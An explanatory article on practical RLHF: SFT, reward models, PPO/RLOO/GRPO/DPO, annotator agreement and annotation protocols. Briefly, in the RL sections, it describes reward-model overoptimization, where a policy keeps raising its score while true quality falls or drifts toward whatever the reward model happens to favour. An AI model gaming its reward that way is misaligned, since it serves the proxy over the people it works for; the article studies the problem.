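# Practical RLHF pipelines: consistent human preference data, reward-model accuracy, and the shift between SFT and RL data

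## What are the stages of an RLHF pipeline, and what data does each one use?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. A language model first learns to predict text. Developers fit it to a very large collection of documents, and it learns to give a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A model that predicts text well may still answer questions badly, since a likely continuation of a question on a web page may be another question. RLHF is one of the main methods developers use to train the model to answer well.

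Researchers developed RLHF around 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots, and from 2019 they applied it to language models that summarise text. The classic example of a general assistant trained this way is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that their annotators preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

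An RLHF pipeline has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write example responses and the model learns to reproduce them. In reward modelling, people compare responses, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the dataset contains only prompts. The language model generates the responses and the reward model scores them, so people don't have to read them. The text at each stage comes from a different source, which causes many of the practical difficulties of RLHF.

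### Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations

An SFT example is a prompt and a response that somebody considers good. Training raises the probability of the response token by token, as in pretraining on documents, but developers usually don't train on the prompt's tokens. The model therefore learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Nathan Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2* of his RLHF course. The resulting model is the first version of the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$.

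For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked model responses and answered delicate prompts. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flagging and the ranking. The contractors who passed wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons for the reward model and did the main evaluations of the finished models.

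The SFT training set had 12,725 prompts, of which contractors wrote 11,295 and OpenAI API customers submitted 1,430. The prompts were somewhat less varied than this count suggests, because the researchers built several training examples from a single instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. The demonstrations were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' prompts and 88 for the customers'.

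Few developers would now build an SFT set this way. According to Lambert, strong language models write most SFT responses, and people write them mainly for new kinds of tasks, such as professional work in healthcare or law. He estimates that about a million prompts are enough. The amount of text has grown faster than the number of prompts because reasoning models train on much longer responses. The open model Tülu 3 (2024) used about 300 million tokens of SFT data, and Olmo 3, about a year later, used about 20 billion.

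### A reward model trained on preference pairs

Imitation is not enough for qualities such as tone, tact or creativity, where no single response is correct. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives the usual reason for the next stage, which is that people find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one. Each data point is a *preference pair*, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label showing which one an annotator preferred.

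OpenAI collected these pairs in bulk by asking contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36 comparisons, minus any ties, which the researchers dropped. The training set covered 33,207 prompts and about ten times as many pairs.

To turn pairs into scores, developers need an assumption about how a score relates to a choice. Nearly all of them take the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

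$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other (the loser). The reward model $r_\phi$, with adjustable parameters $\phi$, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the difference in scores into that probability. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%.

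Training looks for the parameters under which the annotators' actual choices were most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. If the reward model puts the preferred response two points ahead, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss. If it puts that response two points behind, the pair adds about 2.13. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the training, including "mistakes" that are really careless labels or honest differences of taste between annotators.

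The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change its result. A reward of 3.2 therefore has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

A reward model is usually a language model with its final layer, which outputs next-token probabilities, replaced by one that outputs a single number. OpenAI used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. When the researchers shuffled all the response pairs together, the model overfitted in a single pass over the data, because pairs from the same ranking share responses and each response therefore appeared several times. Keeping all the pairs for a prompt in one training batch prevented this.

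### Reinforcement learning on prompts alone

The RL stage of InstructGPT used 31,144 prompts, all from customers, with no human labels. In each round of training, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring responses more probable. OpenAI ran 256,000 rounds, so each prompt came up about eight times, with a new response each time.

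The aim is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of prompts and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with its adjustable parameters $\theta$. The notation $y \sim \pi_\theta$ means that the policy itself generates the responses. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, usually as SFT left it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from that copy: it is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

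For a single response, the objective subtracts $\beta$ times that logarithm from the reward. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, which makes the penalty weak but not negligible. A 100-token response loses one point of reward if the policy makes each token about 1.65 times as probable as the SFT model did, because the logarithm is then 50.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Without such a restraint, training can keep raising the score after true quality has begun to fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this failure overoptimization.

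The common algorithms for optimizing this objective sample responses from the policy and compare each response's reward with a baseline, which is the expected reward. They then make responses above the baseline more likely and responses below it less likely.

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), estimates the baseline with an additional trained model, the value model, and clips each update so that the policy gains nothing by moving far in one step.
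- REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) generates several responses to the same prompt and takes as the baseline for each one the average reward of the others.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), also generates a group of responses per prompt, but it subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation.

Suppose four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6. For the best response, RLOO subtracts the mean of the other three scores, which is 2, and gets 4. GRPO subtracts the mean of all four scores, which is 3, and then rescales the result.

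The practical difference is mostly in memory use, since PPO may need four models loaded at once: the policy, the reference copy, the reward model and the value model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argued that much of PPO's complexity is unnecessary for language models. After SFT, a policy already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the unstable updates that PPO is designed to prevent seldom occur. In the paper's runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. The KL penalty has also become less common. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), notes that many training runs on reasoning tasks, where a program can check the answer, omit it entirely.

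### Best-of-N sampling and DPO

A reward model can be useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-N sampling, the policy generates $N$ responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy does not change, but every answer requires generating $N$ responses. Some developers also fine-tune the policy on the highest-scoring responses, using the reward model as a filter for SFT data.

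Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model instead. Rafailov and colleagues started from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has an exact formula, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives $\beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The extra term is intractable to compute, but the Bradley-Terry model uses only differences between two responses to the same prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself. Write $s_\theta(x, y) = \beta\big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ for the score that the policy implicitly gives a response. DPO then minimises the average, over all the preference pairs, of

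$$-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with the policy's own log-probabilities in place of the scores. DPO needs no sampling during training, and in the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, it did at least as well as PPO. Ahmadian and colleagues later found that RLOO outperformed DPO on every dataset and model they tried. They attributed this to the fresh samples that RL draws during training, whereas DPO learns from pairs collected beforehand, possibly from another model. Rafailov and colleagues had anticipated this mismatch and advised fine-tuning the reference policy on the preferred responses before DPO when the model that produced the pairs is unavailable.

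### One prompt at three stages

Lambert illustrates a comparison with the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." For SFT, a contractor answers the prompt in her own style, and the model trains on her sentence. For the reward model, the SFT model generates the candidate answers. In Lambert's pair, the better answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short wavelengths more, while the worse one ends with "it's basically just physics". The annotator's choice is easy, and the reward model learns from it to associate the scientific term with a high score.

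After thousands of RL updates, the policy in this example might name Rayleigh scattering in nearly every sentence it generates, because the reward model gave those sentences higher scores. The samples would still differ: one adds a clause about sunsets, another opens by praising the question, and a third is sixty words long. Annotators never compared sentences like these, but the reward model has to rank them, and the policy will move towards whichever the reward model happens to score highest.

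Responses from the model being trained are *on-policy*, and responses from any other source are *off-policy*. Razin, Wang and colleagues point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the reward model scores only on-policy responses during RL, while the usual tests of its accuracy use fixed pairs of off-policy responses. Developers can reduce this mismatch by collecting new comparisons of the current model's responses and retraining the reward model. OpenAI did some of this for InstructGPT, but most of its comparisons still came from the SFT models.

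The prompts shift too, which receives less attention. The figures for InstructGPT's training sets show how much:

| Stage | Who wrote the responses | Prompts | Share from customers | Mean prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Contractors | 12,725 | 11% | 408 tokens |
| Reward model | Mostly SFT models, some RL policies | 33,207 | 80% | 199 tokens |
| RL | The policy in training | 31,144 | 100% | 166 tokens |

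The SFT model learned mainly from long prompts that contractors wrote, and RL then trained it on shorter requests from real customers.

### Where the reward comes from now

Rewards now come from other sources as well as human preferences. In *GLM-4.5* (2025), the Chinese laboratory Z.ai combines a reward model trained on human preference annotations with judgements from other AI models and fixed rules for whatever a program can check. For training in instruction-following, it used such rules together with a trained reward model and a model that writes critiques. Z.ai's next report, *GLM-5* (2026), again describes a hybrid of rules and learned reward models. It also brings responses written by human experts back into the RL stage as a reference for style, because Z.ai had noticed that training purely on model-generated text drifts towards verbose and formulaic prose.

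Other pipelines add rubrics to the mixture. A rubric breaks the quality of a response into explicit criteria. A language model judges the response on each one, and the developer combines the verdicts into a single reward. This extends RL to open-ended tasks, but the result depends heavily on the judge, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of supervision for tasks that can't be checked automatically. Some developers have reported better results from rubrics, but expert fields have few direct comparisons because few datasets contain both kinds of judgement from the same experts on the same tasks.

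## How often do annotators agree, and why do they disagree?

A preference pair usually records one person's choice, but a second annotator may choose the other response. In the best-known RLHF projects, two annotators gave the same label to 60% to 80% of pairs. Some researchers treat conflicting labels as mistakes to remove from the data, while others treat them as real differences in what people want from a language model.

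### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. It flatters everybody, because two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement we would expect if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when the annotators always agree.

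Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs and agree on 73, and each picks the first response half the time. By chance, both would pick the first response on 25 pairs and the second on another 25. Chance agreement, $p_e$, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is 0.23/0.50 = 0.46. If each annotator instead picked the first response 80% of the time, chance agreement would be 0.68, and the same 73 agreements would give a kappa of 0.16.

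Many annotation forms offer grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Plain kappa counts a one-step difference between two annotators as heavily as a complete reversal. Quadratic-weighted kappa charges for the square of the distance:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

$O_{ij}$ is the share of items that received label $i$ from one annotator and label $j$ from the other, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. On a five-point scale, a one-step disagreement has a weight of 1, and a disagreement between opposite ends of the scale has a weight of 16. With two labels, the formula reduces to plain kappa.

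Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of annotators, even if each of them labels only some of the items:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. The researcher decides what counts as disagreement, so alpha can treat near misses as partial agreement. For the two annotators who agreed on 73 pairs and preferred neither position, alpha is also 0.46.

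### Published agreement rates

The usual reference point is OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in which hired labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training data and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed 72.6% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports 70% agreement between trained in-house experts and annotators hired from the general public.

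These figures can't be used to rank the projects, partly because they measure agreement between different groups of people. OpenAI's 72.6% is how often its contractors agreed with each other, while Anthropic's 63% is how often its crowd workers agreed with its researchers. Anthropic picked its crowd workers for the quality of their writing and largely let them decide what "helpful" meant. OpenAI screened its contractors partly for agreement with its researchers. That should have raised OpenAI's figure, although a separate group of contractors who never took the screening test agreed with each other even more often, at 77.3%.

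The number of labels also affects how much agreement to expect by chance. Yan and colleagues let annotators call a tie, which gave them three labels. If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be 33%, and 70% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.55. InstructGPT's raw agreement is higher, but its kappa is only 0.45 if the two responses won equally often, because chance agreement would then be 50%. In Yan and colleagues' test of 209 pairs, the two groups picked opposite winners 4.5% of the time. In nearly all their disagreements, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner.

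Some comparisons are also harder than others. In the summarisation project, OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time when comparing two summaries from the same RL policy, and about 80% when comparing a supervised model's summary with one written by a person. The wording of the question also affects agreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers agreed on 61.65% of pairs when they gave one overall preference, but on 69.00% when asked only about helpfulness and 66.53% when asked only about safety.

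### What annotators disagree about

A single agreement percentage doesn't show why annotators disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for reasons in the individual labels behind two public datasets, whose creators had previously released only the combined labels.

MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each. Each annotator picks the better response or calls a tie, and marks any preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each, who score the helpfulness of each response separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues converted these scores into preferences by subtracting one from the other, treating a one-point difference as slight and anything larger as significant. They also restored the pairs that HelpSteer2's public release had left out because annotators disagreed too much.

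They counted a pair as diverging if the annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every label was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. These values are not directly comparable with the 0.46 in the example above, because they also fall when annotators agree on the winner but not on the margin.

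The researchers then read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories:

| Apparent cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
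| Complexity, or how much the reader should already know | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on grounds of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model lacks the ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Factual errors or broken text in a response | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because annotators can disagree about a pair for several reasons. In a typical case, two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answered in 356 words and the other in 53. Refusals are a much more common cause of disagreement in MultiPref, probably because some of its prompts come from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

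To check the categories, three of the researchers independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. They agreed fairly well, with an alpha of 0.68 on MultiPref and 0.62 on HelpSteer2, giving partial credit for overlapping sets of causes. But the causes they chose are still guesses made after the fact. Two responses nearly always differ in length, so length is an easy cause to name. The table also has no row for annotators who were tired or clicked the wrong button. Its last row covers errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or forgive. The study therefore shows only that most disagreements could have had a sensible reason.

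### Reward models on contested pairs

When annotators are split over a pair of responses, a reward model should score the two closer together than when annotators agree. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested them on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset. For a model trained to predict HelpSteer2's helpfulness scores directly, the average gap between the two responses was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 when most of them called the pair a tie. When annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34, closer to that of a clear win than to that of a tie.

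Training on every annotator's label did not solve the problem, even though the usual practice of training on the majority label hides the minority from the reward model. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the gap in scores separates contested pairs from agreed ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen contested pair ranks as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed pair, and guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley-Terry reward model got 0.458 when trained on majority labels and 0.438 when trained on all labels.

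Their alternative is a distributional reward model, which gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two responses then has a distribution too:

$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A - \mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

The correlation $\rho$ accounts for people scoring similar responses similarly. During training, the researchers set it from the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. They counted a score difference of less than 0.5 in either direction as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a significant preference. Training adjusts the means and deviations until the predicted share of each label matches the share of annotators who chose it.

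When two responses have equal mean rewards, how much annotators disagree depends on the standard deviation of the difference between their rewards. If it is 0.5, the model predicts that 68% of annotators will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If it is 2, the model predicts that only 20% will call a tie and 45% will have a significant preference, split evenly between the two responses. An ordinary reward model would give a gap of zero in both cases.

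On MultiPref, the distributional model raised AUROC from 0.458 to 0.615 and picked the preferred response as accurately as the Bradley-Terry model (66.4% against 66.3%). On HelpSteer2, a related model that predicts the probability of each score from 1 to 5 reached 0.648, about 0.16 above the standard models, but was slightly less accurate at picking the preferred response. These gains are modest, since Skywork, an off-the-shelf reward model, already had 0.494 on MultiPref, and a developer who used the distributional model to find contested pairs would still make many mistakes at 0.615.

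Using a language model as a judge instead of a reward model doesn't remove the problem. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs annotators disagreed on and 73.1% of the pairs they agreed on. When annotators were split between a response that complied and one that refused, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time.

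### Noise or taste?

The Bradley-Terry model allows for disagreement but treats all disagreement the same way. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, the model gives A a lead of 0.41 points, whether everybody found the responses nearly equal or 60% strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, so no training method can distinguish these cases using that pair alone.

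The noise view is that one response in each pair is better and annotators sometimes pick the wrong one. If two annotators make mistakes independently and equally often, 73% agreement means that each gets about 16% of pairs wrong. Some labels do look like mistakes. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, the public version of Anthropic's data, and found that the models' average preference contradicted the human label on about 25% of pairs. In one of these pairs, a user had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the annotator had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. GPT-4 mostly agreed with the reward models, matching only 16% of the human labels that the models contradicted most strongly and 96% of those they supported most strongly. When OpenAI's summarisation researchers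 discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. This also supports the noise view, because settled differences in taste would be harder to resolve, though colleagues may also give way to each other.

Other evidence suggests that differences in taste explain more of the disagreement than mistakes do. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, re-annotated part of HH-RLHF and examined the pairs on which their own annotators disagreed. They attributed 28% of these disagreements to subjective questions, 29% to different criteria and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, so plain mistakes can explain only a few. Expertise doesn't necessarily lead to agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), mental-health experts disagreed because they worked from different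 professional frameworks.

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares the two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts who make up MultiPref's four annotators. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of pairs. On the 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Chance could account for much of this apparent difference between crowd workers and experts. If every annotator made random mistakes on 16% of pairs and nobody marked ties, the two groups would choose opposite winners on about 7% of such pairs.

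Another of Jha's results is harder to explain as noise. The two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of pairs when the models that wrote the responses were close in quality, and on 51% when they were far apart, although the exact percentages depend on how one breaks ties within a group. If the disagreements were careless mistakes, they should have become rarer as the gap widened. They cancelled out when Jha ranked MultiPref's six models, so both groups produced the same ranking, but they remain in the individual pairs on which a reward model trains.

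Annotators may also find both responses acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, with three people judging three responses to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. One example in the paper is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957 for Malaya or 1963 for the larger federation. The 79% figure is weaker evidence of cultural difference than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would have produced a figure of about 80%. The study does show that a forced choice can make annotators reject a response that most people would accept.

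Annotators may sometimes have no preference to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) applies an old finding from survey research, that people readily answer questions on which they have no opinion. Yeh and colleagues describe a similar problem in HH-RLHF, where some pairs contain two harmful or two irrelevant responses, but the form had no "both are bad" option. The annotator had to pick one, and the reward model then trains on that choice as if it were a real preference.

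All of these causes contribute to disagreement, but nobody has measured well how much each one contributes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that disagreement is a legitimate part of the data, but acknowledges that separating it from error is still difficult in practice. The obvious test is to ask the same annotator again, since their tastes should mostly persist, unlike their mistakes.

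### Estimates of noise in public datasets

Some researchers nevertheless put a single number on the noise in a dataset. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, published these estimates:

| Dataset | Source of the labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
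| UltraFeedback | AI | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

The last two figures, for HH-RLHF and SHP, are the shares of samples that Cleanlab flagged. Cleanlab is a software library that compares each label with a trained classifier's prediction and flags those the classifier confidently contradicts. The figures measure how hard the labels are to predict, and a label can be hard to predict because it is wrong, because the pair is close, because tastes differ or because the classifier is poor. So they don't show that HH-RLHF's labels are only a little better than coin tosses or that SHP's are nearly worthless, as they would if they were true error rates.

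For HH-RLHF, Pan and colleagues probably also split each pair and labelled the chosen response good and the rejected one bad. Their method scores one response at a time, and their 321,600 samples are about twice the number of comparisons that Anthropic collected. Such labels make little sense in isolation, because the rejected response in a strong pair may be much better than the chosen one in a weak pair. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) gives an idea of the size of the effect. Its classifier was 5 to 15 percentage points less accurate when it judged single responses as chosen or rejected than when it compared the two responses in a pair. HelpSteer and UltraFeedback score every response, so they avoid this problem, and their estimates are low.

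Anthropic's agreement figure also makes 39% look too high. If its researchers and crowd workers made mistakes equally often, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25%. Even if the researchers were always right, the crowd workers would have been wrong 37% of the time. The 25% figure happens to match the share of labels that Wang and colleagues' ten reward models contradicted, but those models were all trained on the same labels and may make the same mistakes. In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) defined errors more carefully. They had GPT-4 judge each HH-RLHF pair four times and classed an even split as ambiguous, with separate categories for toxic, identical and empty responses.

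A low estimate doesn't guarantee good labels either. An AI system labelled UltraFeedback, and if it consistently favours a certain style, a classifier will learn that preference and flag few labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tested the same dataset with an independent reward model, which disagreed with about 25% of the orderings, four times Cleanlab's figure. People agreed with UltraFeedback's labels only 59% to 68% of the time.

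## Which annotation protocols make different annotators label alike?

Developers can make annotators label more alike by changing whom they hire, what instructions they give and what appears on the screen. Deleting labels that don't match also raises the published agreement figure, but it doesn't change how annotators judge responses.

Few developers disclose how they collect preference data. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert calls this the most opaque part of the pipeline after pretraining and names Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets as the best public exceptions. The HelpSteer papers, from teams led by Zhilin Wang, include the annotation guidelines and some figures for annotator agreement before filtering.

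### Choosing the annotators

Besides setting a 75% agreement target, OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT required candidates to score about 6 out of 7 for their written answers to delicate prompts and to name the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive text. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so Ouyang and colleagues used these self-assessments to assemble a team that covered many groups.

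A test like this removes people who misread the task or rush through it, but it also removes people who understand the task and disagree with the researchers, so their disagreement never appears in the data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists two separate screening criteria, agreement among annotators and agreement with experts. A group can do well on the first and badly on the second if all its members miss the same errors. OpenAI's test may not have raised agreement, since its unscreened contractors had a higher agreement rate.

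Anthropic screened workers far more lightly in 2022. Its researchers judged the roughly 20 most prolific crowd workers, who had produced about 80% of the data at that point, on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. They hoped that varied data from a loosely managed crowd would be worth as much as a smaller, carefully checked set. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports one drawback, which is that workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Two workers who both made this mistake would have counted as agreeing.

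For Nvidia's first *HelpSteer* dataset (2023), about 200 annotators took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) went further and required a relevant degree for science questions, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency in the language for non-English prompts. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Expertise should reduce disagreements that arise when one annotator spots an error and another misses it, but it is unlikely to do much to reduce disagreements about tone or length.

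### Guidelines and calibration

When Yeh and colleagues re-annotated Anthropic's data, they traced about two thirds of the disagreements to annotators who used different criteria or set different thresholds for the same one. Written guidelines can specify both the criteria and the thresholds. Nvidia's second project collected ratings of single responses and also comparisons between them, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) released the comparisons separately. Annotators had to rank responses on whether they followed the instructions, then on factual correctness, formatting and clarity, with earlier criteria outweighing later ones. They could choose "slightly better" only if the responses were equal on the first two criteria, and were supposed to choose "much better" if only one response was correct.

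Developers choose which criterion takes priority, and they can change that choice within a project. For InstructGPT, OpenAI told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor who saw the same pair at both stages could have followed the instructions each time and still given opposite labels.

Some rules make annotators agree by telling them what to prefer, without resolving their underlying disagreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* instructs annotators to choose the shorter of two responses that are otherwise tied. Zhang and colleagues found that length and detail were the most common apparent cause of disagreement, so this rule probably makes labels noticeably more consistent. But it ignores the preferences of readers who like long answers.

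Vague criteria are easier to fix. *BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, used 70 full-time crowd workers, who at first disagreed with the researchers about what made a response harmful, such as whether a factually wrong answer counted and how an assistant should discuss gun control. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15% after they changed their approach. OpenAI similarly stopped asking contractors whether a response was "potentially harmful", because they had to guess how somebody might use it. It asked instead about specific features, such as sexual content or insults to a protected group. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a further step, collecting a separate label for each rule. This removes disagreement about how much each rule matters, at least until the developer has to combine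 the labels into one reward.

Guidelines can't cover everything, so annotators also need practice. OpenAI's summarisation project had a thorough routine, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* sets out:

1. The researchers compared many summaries themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few hired labellers and only then drafted instructions.
2. New labellers did paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons they saw at once which summary the researchers had chosen, and why.
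3. OpenAI kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.
4. During the main work, 10% to 20% of each labeller's comparisons came from a shared pool, and OpenAI showed labellers the cases on which they differed.
5. Labellers could raise difficult comparisons in a chat room, in office hours or on video calls.

Calibration of this kind removes misunderstandings. It also teaches labellers to predict what the researchers would choose, which is useful only if the researchers are right; otherwise the labels just look consistent. Calibration also costs money. Lambert describes a typical contract for human data as worth about $500,000, and says much of the first batches is thrown away while the goals and methods are being settled.

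### The comparison screen

Annotators may favour a response because of where it appears. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the second response won 41.6% of comparisons and the first 36.5%. Annotators may have favoured whichever response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order for each annotator stops position bias from always helping the same response, so the bias averages out over several labels, though each annotator remains biased. If every annotator sees the same order, a shared position bias raises agreement, so randomising should lower measured agreement even though it improves the protocol.

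The number of responses on the screen also matters. OpenAI's contractors ranked up to nine at a time for InstructGPT. Nvidia cut the number from four to two between its first and second datasets to reduce annotators' mental effort, and had them rate the two responses consecutively so that the scores would be consistent with each other.

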